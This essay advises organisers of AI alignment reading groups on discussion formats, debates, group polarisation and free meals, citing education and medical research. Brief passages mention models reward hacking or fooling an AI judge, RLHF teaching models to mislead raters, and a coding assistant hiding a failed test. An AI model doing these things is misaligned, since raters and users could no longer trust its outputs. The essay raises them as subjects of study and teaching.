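Many university lecturers use peer instruction, which resembles the vote followed by pair discussion. The lecturer asks a multiple-choice conceptual question, and students answer alone, try to convince their neighbours, and answer again. *Peer Instruction* (Crouch and Mazur, 2001) reports results from introductory physics at Harvard. In 1990, students taught with traditional lectures made 25% of the possible improvement on a standard mechanics test. In 1991, a different group taught with peer instruction made 49%. The two groups had similar scores at the start, but students were not randomly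 assigned to the methods.

In *Why Peer Discussion Improves Student Performance on In-Class Concept Questions*, Smith and colleagues (2009) tested whether students in a genetics course improved after such discussions because they understood more or because they copied whoever sounded confident. Students answered 52% of questions correctly on their own and 68% after talking to their neighbours. They then answered a new question on the same concept alone, before learning the answer to the first, and got 73% right. The researchers concluded that discussion improved understanding even in groups where nobody had originally known the answer. This seems to conflict with what BlueDot's participants said about technical breakouts, but the genetics students had attended lectures on the subject and chose from a few possible answers, whereas BlueDot's pairs faced open questions about papers they had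 struggled to read.

Peer instruction uses questions that have a right answer, so the research better supports using it to discuss how RLHF works than when powerful AI will arrive. A facilitator could ask, "The reward model gives an answer a very high score. Does this mean the answer is true, that raters would probably like it, or that the model is confident?" People vote, talk in pairs and vote again. Anyone who still chooses the first option has missed the week's main point, which is that the score predicts what raters would like, not what is true.

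The evidence is stronger for retrieval practice, the recall from memory that Lens Academy asks for after each chapter. In Roediger and Karpicke's *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006), students read a short passage and then either reread it or wrote down what they could remember. Five minutes later, the rereaders recalled slightly more (81%, against 75%), but a week later they recalled 42%, against 56% for those who had practised recall. Rowland's (2014) meta-analysis of such experiments found an average advantage over restudying of half a standard deviation, which would move an average student ahead of about 69% of those who only restudied. This is a good reason to have teachers put their notes away in a teach-swap-explain, and to begin some sessions with a few minutes of writing from memory. However, most of these experiments tested how well people remembered material, not how well they could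 judge an argument.

Teach-swap-explain also resembles the jigsaw classroom, in which each pupil learns one part of a topic and teaches it to the rest of a small group. Results for this method are much less consistent. In John Hattie's widely cited ranking of influences on learning, it has an effect of 1.20 standard deviations, which is very large for a teaching method. But Stanczak and colleagues (2022), in *Do Jigsaw Classrooms Improve Learning Outcomes?*, ran five experiments with school pupils and found no evidence that the method improved learning. Its success may depend on how well pupils teach each other. In BlueDot's version, a few people also explain their partner's topic to the group, which gives the facilitator a chance to correct at least those explanations.

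Alec Jacobson and Colin Raffel designed another format, *Role-Playing Paper-Reading Seminars*, for university seminars on machine learning papers. Each student reads the week's paper in a particular role. One reviews it as if for a conference, an "archaeologist" finds an earlier paper that influenced it and a later one that built on it, and a "hacker" implements a small part of it. Others propose a follow-up project, pitch a product based on the paper, or assess its effects on society. Their account explains how to run the seminar but doesn't measure how much students learn.

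Most of these roles require several hours of work and some knowledge of the field, so the format suits people who have finished an introductory programme. Newcomers could try a simpler version. While reading an RLHF paper, one person looks for the claim with the weakest evidence, another draws a diagram of the training process, and a third thinks of a product in which the method would cause trouble. This gives each person a reason to speak, although the one drawing the diagram may pay little attention to the evidence.

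### The case for looser talk

Exercises break up time that participants might have used to follow an argument to its end. The longest whole-group discussion in the template is 21 minutes, and it has to cover two to four participants' case studies. A few participants in the March 2024 course felt rushed, and BlueDot removed some less important parts of its activities to leave more time for unstructured discussion. Interviewees praised facilitators who departed from the timetable to let a good discussion run slightly over or cut a poor one short.

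Structured prompts and exercises may not teach people to reason well. Jones thought the June 2024 discussions contributed somewhat to critical thinking, but not very directly. Participants can fill in every box in a shared document without having to answer a second objection. In a longer conversation, people usually have a prepared reply to the first objection and only start thinking when somebody objects to that reply.

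One alternative is to spend the whole session on a single question. The effective altruism group at the University of California, Irvine, tried this three times with six to eight people. After a short introduction, participants divided the question into parts, chose which part to work on, researched it in small groups for about 30 minutes, and reported back. One meeting was about the viability of high-protein foods that avoid suffering. According to the organiser, all three meetings went well, although only around half of the participants had completed the group's introductory programme. The organiser thought it helped to have a more experienced researcher in each small group.

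An alignment cohort could spend a session on whether more careful raters would solve the main problems of RLHF. One group would look for mistakes that careful raters could catch, another would look for tasks that even experts can't check, and a third would find out what happens when AI systems help the raters. All three could then try to agree on an answer. This requires some structure at the start, but far less than BlueDot's template. Participants also have a reason to listen to each other's reports, because they need them to answer the question.

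In winter 2023–24, MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, also built each weekly discussion around one question on which research priorities depend. The discussions lasted an hour to an hour and a half. MATS chose this format partly because an earlier group had been much better at writing concrete research plans than at explaining how the research would help, and it kept the single weekly question in summer 2024. But its scholars already do research in the field, and newcomers might run out of things to say about one question after half an hour.

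Longer meetings avoid some of the conflict. The *AGI Strategy course* at AI Safety Montréal, which began in November 2026, uses BlueDot's curriculum but meets for three hours each week, with reading and exercises beforehand. An extra hour could fit a whole discussion without timers, if people still have the energy on a Monday evening. Groups could also meet twice a week. In a discussion under *How educational courses help build fields*, someone planning two sessions a week suggested using the end of the first to choose questions for the second, which would give people time to look things up and think in between.

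A two-hour campus session probably works best with structured exercises at the start and open discussion afterward. Five minutes of writing and ten minutes in pairs are enough to get everyone talking and reveal disagreements. The facilitator can write the most interesting one on the board and let the cohort argue about it for the next half hour, stepping in only when someone hasn't spoken or the facts are wrong. The cohort will need more exercises in the first weeks and in any week with difficult technical material. By week six, a group of five who know each other may need only a question to discuss.

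## When does a debate help people learn, and when does it get in the way?

In a debate, people are usually given a side to argue, whereas in a vote on a statement they say what they think. Being given a side can make them take the opposing view seriously or only make them more stubborn, and the result depends a good deal on the format. In a public debate, invited speakers argue over a motion in front of an audience. In a debate with assigned sides, members of a class or cohort argue for or against a claim while the others listen. In structured academic controversy, two pairs argue opposite sides, swap, and then write a joint view.

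"AI safety via debate", a research proposal that newcomers may meet in the syllabus, is different from all of these. *Discussion Group*, a student group's announcement, explains that AI systems would argue with each other before a human judge, in the hope that a careful judge is easier to convince of the truth than of a lie. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that adding a debate opponent during training made a model less likely to fool the AI judge scoring its answers. That result is not evidence about whether students learn from debating.

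### Public debates

On 20 February 2024, student societies at University College London held a debate on whether AI is an existential threat to humanity, meaning one that could cause human extinction or something comparably bad. Two speakers argued each side, and the recording, UCL AI Society's *Debate* (2024), lasts an hour and 41 minutes. According to Harrison's *Some thoughts from a University AI Debate* (2024), 60 to 70 people came, about ten times the usual attendance. That was about half of the 131 registrations listed on the event page, *AI Safety Debate*.

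Harrison, one of the organisers, thinks the crowd came mainly because a debate is more entertaining than a talk or workshop. That makes a debate good publicity, though Harrison doesn't say how many of the audience later joined a reading group.

It is harder to say what the audience learned. At one point a speaker asked who thought AI was an existential risk. Harrison remembers about two thirds raising their hands, and guesses that less than a quarter had read anything on AI safety. But nobody asked the question at the start, so we can't tell from the show of hands whether the speakers changed anyone's mind. People could also see how their friends voted. Anonymous votes before and after the debate could have addressed both problems in a few minutes.

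Harrison had worried that the event would polarise people, but the speakers agreed that AI could transform society, that misuse was a serious risk, and that regulation and safety testing mattered. One speaker against the motion, Jack Stilgoe, seemed surprised to hear that safety testing could serve both people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction. Harrison suspects that the debate would have gone differently with opponents who want AI developed as fast as possible. Moderate opponents make for a friendlier debate, but the audience does not hear the position furthest from the organisers' own.

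Most people at a public debate only listen. Arthur Vining Davis Foundations' *Great campus debate promotes civic discourse initiative* describes a campus debate in Utah that had no teams. Two speakers had prepared, and the rest volunteered from the audience, alternating between the two sides. The audience also passed questions to the chair, who put them to the speaker.

Boeree describes another variation in *Anti-debate Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball on AI policy*, in which a forecaster of AI progress and a policy writer debated whether governments should regulate advanced AI. After arguing in the usual way, each had to make the best case for the other's view and criticise their own arguments, and the two then looked for common ground. Boeree calls the format experimental. It seems well suited to a reading group's guest evening, because newcomers hear which objections each speaker takes seriously.

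### Debating a paper in class

Stanford University's *Debate* sets out a 28-minute schedule for course debates on a paper's approach. The team in favour speaks for five minutes, followed by the team against. The other students are then randomly assigned to a team and spend five minutes helping it plan its reply. After three minutes of questions, each team speaks for another five minutes. Listeners may interrupt with questions of up to 15 seconds, except in the first and last minute of a speech. Each student debates at least twice during the course, once for an approach and once against one.

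Princeton University's *COS 598A* (2025), a graduate seminar on AI safety and alignment, scheduled two panels a week, each lasting 30 to 45 minutes. A presenter summarises a paper in at most eight minutes. Two proponents then argue for it as if they were reviewers who wanted it published, and two critics point out its weaknesses. The proponents reply, the panel argues back and forth, and the rest of the class joins in.

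Before class, everyone in the audience writes a few sentences on what they liked and disliked about the paper and scores it from 1 to 10. They score it again after the discussion and see how the class's score has changed. The course page gives no results. A change would show that the panel had persuaded people, but possibly with a bad argument. The early score is still useful, because people have to read the paper and commit to an opinion before they hear anyone else's.

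Critics in the Princeton debates also have to say which experiment is missing, not just call the experiments unconvincing. A reading group could adopt this rule without the rest of the format, which depends on a class of almost three hours and on grades, with the debates counting for 35% of the final mark.

### What an assigned side does to the debater

People who argue for a side tend to start believing it. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, which randomly assigned them to argue for or against each motion. After debaters had 15 minutes to prepare, the researchers asked them how likely various factual statements were to be true, and paid them for accuracy. Debaters gave probabilities about 7 percentage points more favourable to the motion when assigned to argue for it than when assigned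 to argue against it. After an hour's debate, the gap was still about 5 points.

Debaters also became more confident in the strength of their side. Both sides estimated how likely the side in favour was to win most of the parallel debates in other rooms. Their estimates differed by about 6 points before the debate and 8 points after it, even though debaters counted more arguments for the other side afterwards than before. More experienced and more successful debaters shifted less in their factual beliefs, but their confidence shifted as much as other debaters'. Offering ten times as much money for accuracy made no clear difference.

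The effects on factual beliefs and confidence were about a quarter of a standard deviation, and Schwardmann and colleagues put their estimates at around a fifth of the average in laboratory studies. A reading group needn't avoid debates because of effects this size. But in a cohort of six with three people on each side, the two sides' opinions may move further apart while the average hardly changes, and an organiser who compares only the averages would miss this.

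The effect arose partly because debaters thought harder about arguments for their own side. A natural remedy is to have each person prepare both sides of the same claim. Stanford's rule may not achieve this, because arguing against one paper in March doesn't undo the effect of arguing for a different one in February. However, debaters in the competitions didn't swap sides, so the study can't show whether swapping would remove the effect.

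### The Harvard-MIT debate on RLHF

The Harvard group planned a debate in November 2022 on whether RLHF research does more good than harm. Members would argue for their own views and try to agree. *Recommend HAIST resources for assessing the value of RLHF* divides the members into optimists and pessimists. Optimists favoured work such as helping raters judge difficult answers. Pessimists thought such work was at best neutral, partly because it could hide a model's bad behaviour and lead people to take the problem less seriously. Many people had mixed views. Someone might think that most RLHF research was harmful unless human oversight improved a great deal, and so support only research on oversight.

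The members had a practical reason to settle the question, since they would soon have to choose which alignment jobs to take. In the first week, they planned to read in small groups and write down exactly where they disagreed. They would debate those points a week later. The organisers expected to poll everyone before and after. They also had to ask the public for reading suggestions, because few researchers had written out their full reasoning.

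The debate went ahead, and by the end of the term the Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment were working on a joint document summarising it. An organiser had doubted beforehand that anybody would volunteer to write one. Their report on the term doesn't include poll results, so it is unclear whether people came closer to agreement.

Spreading the debate over two meetings gave members a week to think about the disagreements before arguing about them. But it was for people who already knew the subject. Newcomers with one hour need a smaller question and more guidance, which structured academic controversy can provide.

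### Structured academic controversy

The method is also called constructive controversy. Johnson, Johnson and Smith (2000) set out its five steps for university teachers in *Constructive Controversy*. Students work in groups of four, divided into two pairs.

1. Each pair prepares the best case for its assigned side.
2. Each pair presents its case, while the other pair takes notes and asks about anything unclear.
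3. The pairs argue freely, asking for evidence and answering attacks.
4. They swap, and each pair argues for the other side as sincerely and forcefully as it can.
5. Everyone drops their side, and the four write a position they can all accept.

*Academic Controversies*, a handout also by Johnson, Johnson and Smith (2015), adds some practical details. A pair that finds evidence for the other side while preparing has to give it to the other pair. It helps if the pairs change chairs at the swap. They then have to work from their own notes of what the others said, which gives them a reason to listen in step two, when a debater would normally be planning a reply. Neither text gives a time for each step.

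The 2000 article combined earlier studies comparing the method with others. Students who used it learned more than students who debated in front of a judge, by 0.40 standard deviations on average. That would put the average student ahead of about 66% of the debaters. They also liked each other more, by 0.72 standard deviations. But each average comes from only six studies, and the results on learning varied so much between studies (a standard deviation of 0.43) that the true advantage could be close to zero or twice as large. The reported gain in reasoning over debate, 1.35 standard deviations, comes from a single study.

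Johnson and colleagues developed the method and use it in all of their classes, so independent results would be stronger evidence. Their analysis also doesn't compare the method with ordinary open discussion, which is the comparison that matters most to a reading group. The closest comparison is with "concurrence-seeking", in which students avoid disagreement and compromise quickly. The method beat this by 0.68 standard deviations across 15 studies, but any discussion in which people felt free to disagree might do the same. Their students also researched a topic at length, wrote a report and took a test, while a cohort with an hour does none of these.

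### A worked example for beginners

The Harvard question would be a poor choice for newcomers, because much of the answer lies outside any introductory reading on RLHF and depends on claims that nobody in the third week of a programme can check. For example, in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method, argued that people would almost certainly have tried it anyway, and would only have done without it if cruder methods had worked as well. A critic commenting on the same post credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success, and guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have.

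A better claim for a first debate is "RLHF hides a model's faults more than it removes them," because people can argue either side from a basic explanation of the method. An hour might run as follows, with the times adjusted to suit the group.

| Minutes | Step |
|---|---|
| 0–4 | Everyone privately scores the claim from 0 (false) to 10 (true) |
| 4–14 | Each pair prepares one side from the week's text |
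| 14–20 | Each pair presents for three minutes without interruption |
| 20–30 | Open argument |
| 30–33 | Pairs change chairs and prepare the other side |
| 33–39 | Each pair presents the other side for three minutes |
| 39–54 | The four write a joint view and name the point they still disagree on |
| 54–60 | Everyone scores the claim again, and groups compare joint views |

The pair arguing for the claim could start by noting that raters only mark down what they notice. If a wrong answer looks convincing, raters may score it highly, and training will then make such answers more common. The remaining faults will be the ones people are worst at seeing. The pair could add a reader's objection to the Harvard plan, that developers can't fix a problem they can't see.

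The opposing pair could answer that models trained only to continue text already made mistakes, including convincing ones, and that raters remove many of them. Raters can also do better with more time, expert knowledge or help from other AI systems. Developers don't have to rely on raters alone, because they can test a finished model on questions with known answers.

During the open argument, the facilitator could write some invented numbers on the board. Before training, a model gives 100 wrong answers, of which raters would miss 20. After training, it gives 40, of which raters would miss 30. The opposing pair can point out that wrong answers fell by 60%, and the other pair that undetected ones rose by half. Both are right, and they may have been arguing about the meaning of "hides" without noticing.

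The swap should make the remaining disagreement clearer. Someone who has just defended RLHF now has to explain why 30 undetected errors might be worse than 80 obvious ones, and will probably find that the answer depends on who uses the model. A programmer who runs the code will catch some of the 30, but someone asking about a rash probably won't. In their joint view, the four might write that RLHF removes faults that raters can check and may disguise the rest, and that they disagree about how often anyone else will catch what the raters missed. Evidence could help answer that question, so it is a good place to stop. Anyone who wants to go further could read *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a paper on Princeton's list.

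A cohort of eight can form two groups of four. With six people, three on each side is simpler than leaving two without opponents.

### Objections to debating

Debate rewards people who speak well. *Persuasion and self persuasion* (2020), by two of the researchers behind the competition study, describes an earlier experiment in which they manipulated how confident people were about their results on an intelligence test. The more confident people were better at persuading others that they had done well, through both their words and their manner. In an alignment cohort, the person who has read the most blog posts may sound confident even if the posts were wrong.

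A group can reduce this advantage by not declaring a winner and by moving some of the argument onto paper. Calvin Data Science's *W6D3* describes a class on AI in which teams spend eight to ten minutes at each of several stations. Each station has a controversial claim and the notes that earlier teams left. The team adds one argument with a source from the readings and questions one that is already there. Everyone has an assigned position but must also challenge their own side. Because the arguments are on sticky notes, readers can check the sources and aren't influenced by a speaker's tone of voice.

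Debate can also make a weak claim look respectable by giving it half the time. Nobody could make a good case that RLHF guarantees honesty, and a pair assigned to argue it would teach the others something false. The handout by Johnson and colleagues requires at least two well-documented positions, which rules out such claims. The joint view creates a similar risk, because four polite people will often settle on the midpoint. The facilitator should say at the start that the group may decide one side was right. The University of Denver's *Deliberation reflection prompts* (2025) has students decide individually after a debate, before they look for agreement in small groups. Someone who has written down a view may give it up less easily.

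Arguments can also become abstract. The organiser whose research meetings became abstract wondered whether this was partly because they were presented as debates. The Irvine group's organiser suggested holding a short debate on each part of a question instead. The facilitator can also ask for a specific example whenever the conversation becomes abstract. It is easier to discuss whether a particular coding assistant that hid a failed test was deceiving anyone than whether "AI will deceive us".

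The most serious problem with debates in an introductory group is that newcomers may go quiet. They know less than the regular members, and some will dislike confrontation or come from a subject where people argue differently. Working in pairs helps, since nobody has to argue alone. Assigning sides can also help, because a shy person can raise an objection without having to endorse it. But switching sides is hard for someone who barely understands one side. A first debate will probably work better in the third or fourth week than in the first, provided most of the group understands basic concepts such as reward models by then.

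The tone of a debate also matters. Johnson and colleagues found that people in competitive settings tended to reject both their opponents and their opponents' ideas. People were more willing to take in an idea if the person disagreeing with them treated them as competent. A facilitator who hears "that's obviously wrong" should ask the speaker for a reason, and perhaps for a summary of the point they're rejecting.

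### When everyone already agrees

People who join an alignment group are more likely than average to worry about AI, and discussion among like-minded people can strengthen their views. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) had 63 citizens of two Colorado cities, one mostly liberal and one mostly conservative, discuss three political issues with people from their own city. The groups usually had six members, about the size of a cohort. Afterwards, liberals had become more liberal and conservatives more conservative on all three issues, even in their anonymous answers, and the members of each group agreed with each other more.

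Chicago Booth's *Polarization*, an excerpt from a book by Sunstein and Hastie, gives three reasons why discussion tends to move a group further in the direction it already leans. The group hears more arguments for that side. People want the others to think well of them. And people who hesitate become more certain when others agree with them. The effect tends to be stronger in close-knit groups, which is awkward for programmes that also want participants to become friends. It doesn't always lead to mistakes, since a group that leans towards the right answer will move closer to it. But members can't tell from their growing confidence whether their group is moving towards the right answer or away from it.

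Other research suggests that polarisation is avoidable. *Deliberative Distortions?* examined 21 Deliberative Polls, events at which a sample of the public discusses an issue in moderated small groups after reading balanced briefing materials. It found no routine polarisation across 2,601 group-issue combinations, and if anything opinions became slightly more moderate. Opinions can shift a lot at these events. In one deliberation reported by Colorado Politics (2026), Republican support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return home fell from 79% to 40%. Sunstein (2000) attributed the lack of polarisation at such events to their setting, in which participants receive materials with competing claims.

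Rules can help even when everyone in a group leans the same way. For *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (2019), researchers in Finland sorted people by their attitude to a linguistic minority, then randomly assigned them to discussions with or without rules for fair deliberation. Only the groups without rules became more extreme. *Samtal om svenskan* reports the same pattern among 187 Finnish speakers discussing the status of Swedish, but notes that the groups with rules also had facilitators, so either could have made the difference. *Does enclave deliberation polarize opinions?* (Grönlund, Herne and Setälä, 2015) found that people opposed to immigration became more tolerant even when they discussed it only with each other under such rules.

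An alignment cohort has a facilitator and usually some rules, but it may lack balanced materials and people who disagree. Suppose 80% of applicants already think AI is a grave danger. If organisers form cohorts of six at random, about a quarter will have no dissenter, and another 39% will have only one, who will have to decide every week whether to disagree with the rest of the group again.

Programmes can drift into advocacy without anyone intending it. The SU Bath (2024) advertised a talk for its effective altruism society arguing that people may plausibly build superintelligent AI within decades and that it would pursue the wrong goal. The organisers added that they were "very open to being wrong", which is honest, but the audience would still have heard only one side. In a comment on the report by the Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment, an organiser at the University of Southern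 California wrote that many members were still not convinced that AI threatened humanity's survival this century, and that they planned to add more material on the subject. Perhaps the members had never seen the argument properly explained. But they might have understood it and found it weak, in which case more of the same material would serve to persuade them rather than teach them.

There is a reasonable case for like-minded groups. Himmelroos, Rapeli and Grönlund argue in *Talking with like-minded people* that such groups can give people who find disagreement difficult a protected place to take part. A student whose friends laugh at the idea of dangerous AI may need somewhere to think it through. A course on alignment also has to spend most of its time on alignment, rather than debating every week whether AI is dangerous, even though AI researchers still disagree about how likely a catastrophe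 is.

Assigning somebody to play the sceptic is the easiest way to bring in an opposing view, and probably the weakest. Someone worried about AI who is asked to argue that the danger is exaggerated will tend to choose objections they can already answer. A core reading by a real critic, ideally one whom other critics consider good, is better, and a guest who holds the view is better still. Facilitators should give their own opinion late or not at all. At the end of the programme, they could ask everyone to write the strongest case against the group's usual view, then send a few of the answers to someone who believes that case, to check whether they recognise it as their own argument.

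## Do free meals keep people coming?

Campus programmes where participants read during the session also tend to provide food, as AISST and AI Safety UCI did in spring 2026 and CAIAC did in spring 2025. MIT AI Alignment also advertises free food.

An hour of silent reading turns a one-hour discussion into a two-hour meeting, and it is hard to find two hours before the evening when eight students are all free. A meeting from six to eight takes up dinner time. People can eat while they read, so the meal needn't use up much discussion time. According to *Summer AI Safety Intro Fellowships in Boston and Online*, Harvard's in-person cohorts got lunch or dinner in summer 2025, while the shorter online meetings had no meal.

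Organisers generally think free meals are worth the money. In 2024, organisers from 13 groups compared experiences. They were confident that good food helps retention, and thought dinner was often a good choice for evening programmes, but they also credited printed texts and smooth logistics with helping retention. It is unclear how many of them agreed about food, because it was not among the 21 claims that some of them voted on. No alignment group has published a comparison of attendance with and without food.

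### What a meal might change

A meal could keep people coming in at least four ways, each of which predicts something different.

| What the meal does | What an organiser would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Removes a clash with dinner | A clear effect at six in the evening and almost none at three in the afternoon. Plain sandwiches work as well as a good curry, and more people arrive on time. |
| Rewards people for coming | Better food attracts more people at any time of day. Attendance drops when the food stops. |
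| Gives people time to talk informally | Food helps only if people sit down and eat together. The effect takes a few weeks to build up and outlasts the meals. |
| Shows that the group is well run | Food that arrives late does more harm than no food at all. Printed texts and punctual starts help just as much. |

An organiser's reason for providing meals matters because some of these benefits can be had for less money. An organiser who only needs to avoid a clash with dinner can start at half past seven. One who wants people to make friends could take them out once. Georgia Tech's organisers seem to care about the group's image, since their list of things that put students off includes typos, broken QR codes and food that doesn't show up.

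### Free lunches in hospitals

The most relevant measurements come from teaching hospitals, where doctors have to fit lectures into a working day. *If you feed them, they will come* (Segovis, Mueller and colleagues, 2007) studied a weekly lunchtime lecture, known as grand rounds, at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. In June 2003 the organisers began providing a free sandwich, fruit and a drink. Average attendance rose by 38%, from 184 in 29 weeks before the change to 255 in the same weeks of the following year, while the department grew by only 6%.

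Segovis and colleagues had no comparison group and couldn't check whether the lectures had improved. *Strategies for improving attendance at medical grand rounds* (Mueller, Litin and colleagues, 2003), published a month before the free lunches began, reported on five other attempts to raise attendance at the same lectures, including more topical sessions and better publicity. Segovis and colleagues say that the advertising didn't change between their two periods, but better topics could have kept attracting people. They also counted attendees without recording who they were, so they couldn't tell whether the same people came more often.

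In a survey afterwards, 70% of respondents said free food made them more likely to attend. Among residents, who are doctors in specialist training, 44% said "much more likely", compared with 22% of senior staff. Fewer than half of those invited replied. The answers also probably depend on how the question is asked. When *Learners' decisions for attending Pediatric Grand Rounds* asked what motivated people to attend, only 5 of 59 named refreshments, while 50 named clinically useful topics. Lunch may persuade someone to come if they already want to hear the talk.

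*Pizza for medicinal purposes* (Children's Hospital Los Angeles, 2016) reports a smaller effect. Over 11 months, the hospital served pizza at some of its residents' teaching sessions and gave residents an allowance to buy their own food at others. Attendance was nearly 4% higher with pizza, and on-time arrivals rose from 65% to over 75%. Because the hospital paid for lunch either way, the study mainly shows the effect of having food in the room. The better punctuality suggests that residents were no longer stopping to buy lunch on the way. Staff also joke that attendance rises when they order from Panda Express, a restaurant chain, which would support the idea that food acts as a reward, but they haven't tested this.

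*Didactic Teaching Conferences for IM Residents* (Fitzgerald and Wenger, 2003) is more relevant to retention because it tracked individuals, recording which of 81 residents came to each of 199 sessions over a year. Lunch multiplied the odds of attending by 1.26, enough to raise attendance from 50% to about 56%. For residents working on the wards at the time, it multiplied the odds by 1.64, enough to raise attendance from 50% to 62%. Those residents probably had the least time to find lunch elsewhere, so this also fits the idea that food removes a clash between eating and attending. However, attendance still fell by a third over the year, and residents who attended more did no better in their exams.

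Food made no visible difference to attendance at staff meetings in Mayo's radiology department, according to Health Imaging's *JACR*. In the year after the department cancelled its catering to save money, average attendance at seven series of meetings ranged from 33% to 68%, compared with 31% to 72% before. Nearly all the meetings took place over lunch, so attendance should have fallen if the clash with a meal were all that mattered. The researchers suggested that people invested in a meeting come anyway. A keen member of an alignment cohort may be like these radiologists, but someone still deciding whether to continue is probably more like a resident.

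Other obstacles may affect attendance more than food does. For *The Landscape of Adult Neurology Residency Didactic Curricula in the United States*, Sutherland, Gummerson and colleagues (2025) asked the directors of 76 training programmes to estimate attendance at their teaching sessions. Programmes that served food more than rarely averaged 66%, and the others 62%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. But attendance averaged 78% in programmes where somebody else answered the residents' pagers during teaching, against 58% elsewhere. For students, the competing demands include problem sets and exams. Free meals can't do much about those, or about a late start in the semester, which Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment suggested as one reason for MIT's losses in 2022.

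It is also difficult to separate the effect of food from that of other changes organisers make. In *Revitalizing Pediatric Resident Educational Conferences Using Kotter's Eight-Step Change Model*, Nguyen, Sedler and colleagues (2026) report that typical attendance at Stanford's teaching sessions rose from 15 residents to 31 after changes that included free coffee. But the organisers also brought the sessions back in person, chose more useful topics, sent daily reminders, and walked around the hospital rounding people up. A student group that starts serving dinner and hires better facilitators in the same term will have similar difficulty telling which change affected attendance.

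### What long-lived journal clubs have in common

Journal clubs, in which doctors meet to discuss research papers, resemble reading groups more than lectures do. *A review of journal clubs in postgraduate medical education* (1998) found that clubs with high attendance and long lives tended to have compulsory attendance, food, and a programme director who thought the club was important. In *Journal Club in Residency Education* (2018), Gottlieb, King and colleagues noted that studies had found a benefit from both light refreshments and full dinners. They recommend providing food, but grade the evidence 3b on a scale where 1a is the strongest and 5 is expert opinion.

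The evidence is weak because it comes mostly from surveys. *An Analysis of Successful Features of Anesthesiology Journal Clubs* (Brzezinski, Sawatzki and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 80 programme directors about their clubs, 64% of which offered free food. A club counted as successful if it had lasted at least two years and more than half of the residents usually came. After adjustment for other features, clubs with food had 5.5 times the odds of success, but the plausible range ran from 1.06, which is almost no difference, to 28.3. In a separate analysis of the percentage of residents attending, food was not one of the three features that still mattered after adjustment.

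Food might also be a result of success. A popular club can more easily justify a catering budget, and a committed director will find the money. *Planning and executing orthopedic journal clubs* also lists a committed leader among the features that successful clubs share, and such a leader is likely to arrange meals.

Brzezinski and colleagues think food helps because it makes the club a social occasion where residents get to know each other and senior doctors. That seems plausible for an alignment cohort too, since participants often start as strangers. However, the survey didn't measure whether people in clubs with food were closer to each other.

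### What a dinner costs

A weekly dinner for a cohort of eight at $12 a head would cost $768 over eight weeks. If dinner raises retention from 50% to 60%, an average of 4.8 people will finish instead of four, so each extra finisher costs $960. That figure depends heavily on the assumed gain in retention, which nobody has measured.

| Retention without dinner | Retention with dinner | Extra finishers per cohort | Cost of each |
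|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52% | 0.16 | $4,800 |
| 50% | 54% | 0.32 | $2,400 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.8 | $960 |
| 50% | 70% | 1.6 | $480 |

These figures assume that the organiser orders eight dinners every week. If the cohort shrinks steadily from 8 to 4.8 and the organiser orders only for those who remain, the bill falls to $614 and each extra finisher costs about $770.

The hospitals paid much less for each additional attendance than the group in the example would. Pizza in Los Angeles cost $46 per additional resident. Mayo spent about $60,000 a year, or roughly $17 per additional attendance if it held 50 lectures a year and the whole increase was due to the food. In the example, raising retention from 50% to 60% adds only about three attendances over the eight weeks, at about $190 each. Dinner may also make those who stay less likely to skip a week, which would lower the cost per additional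 attendance.

If the only aim is to have more finishers, admitting more people is cheaper than providing dinner. At 50% retention, a cohort needs to start with between nine and ten people instead of eight to gain 0.8 of a finisher. This adds no expense, but each person has less time to speak in the first few weeks. Dinner is easier to justify if the organiser also values the conversation around it, or if there aren't enough applicants to admit more.

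### Objections to feeding people

Some people may come only to eat. This can use up a lot of the budget at an open talk with pizza, but it is less of a problem in a cohort, where people have to apply and then spend two hours on a technical paper. The bigger danger is that the organiser misreads the attendance register. Someone who would have left in week three but stays for the food counts as retained, even if they have stopped doing the reading.

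A group that relies on a grant for its dinners may have to stop serving them partway through a programme. In the Mayo survey, 53% of respondents said they would attend less if the free food ended, although the radiologists kept coming after theirs ended. An organiser who isn't sure of the money should promise food only for the weeks already funded.

Participants may also wonder who is paying for the meals. Drug companies helped fund Mayo's lunches, and 82% of the doctors surveyed disagreed that this gave the companies influence over the lectures. Segovis and colleagues admit that people may be poor judges of such influence, and cite research in which doctors who attended industry-funded events were less likely to report bias. At Mayo, sponsors had no say in the content, and speakers had to disclose their conflicts of interest. An alignment group could follow the same rules and tell participants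 where its money comes from, especially if the donor is an AI company or an organisation that wants to recruit them.

A weekly free dinner from people with an urgent message about the future can look like an inducement. Free pizza is so common on campuses that most students won't question it, but some guests may feel it would be rude to tell their hosts that the argument for AI risk is weak. A facilitator can make it easier to disagree by raising a serious objection first, over dinner. The group should never make the food depend on joining the club or attending another event.

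A badly chosen meal can make someone feel less welcome than no meal would. A Muslim or vegan participant who watches seven others share a pepperoni pizza learns that nobody thought to ask what they could eat. The organiser should use the application form to ask about allergies and dietary and religious requirements, and should label the food. Some people can't safely eat anything from a shared kitchen, so they may prefer to bring their own meal or have the money instead. The time of the meal matters too. In 2027 Ramadan falls mostly in February, when fasting participants would have to watch the others eat at a lunch session but could join a dinner at six, which is after sunset in Boston and London.

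### Cheaper options

Serving snacks instead of meals saves money, and the journal clubs that served only light refreshments seem to have benefited too. But snacks won't replace dinner for someone who came straight from a laboratory class, so they suit a one-hour afternoon meeting or an evening meeting that starts after most people have eaten.

A single shared meal may provide much of the social benefit of weekly dinners. One dinner at $12 a head and seven weeks of snacks at $3 would cost a cohort of eight $264, about a third of the price of weekly dinners. This would match the example's $960 per extra finisher if it raised retention by about three and a half percentage points. The second or third week is a good time for the meal, since people have met by then but may not have decided whether to stay. Georgia Tech's planned coffee shop outings fall at about the same point.

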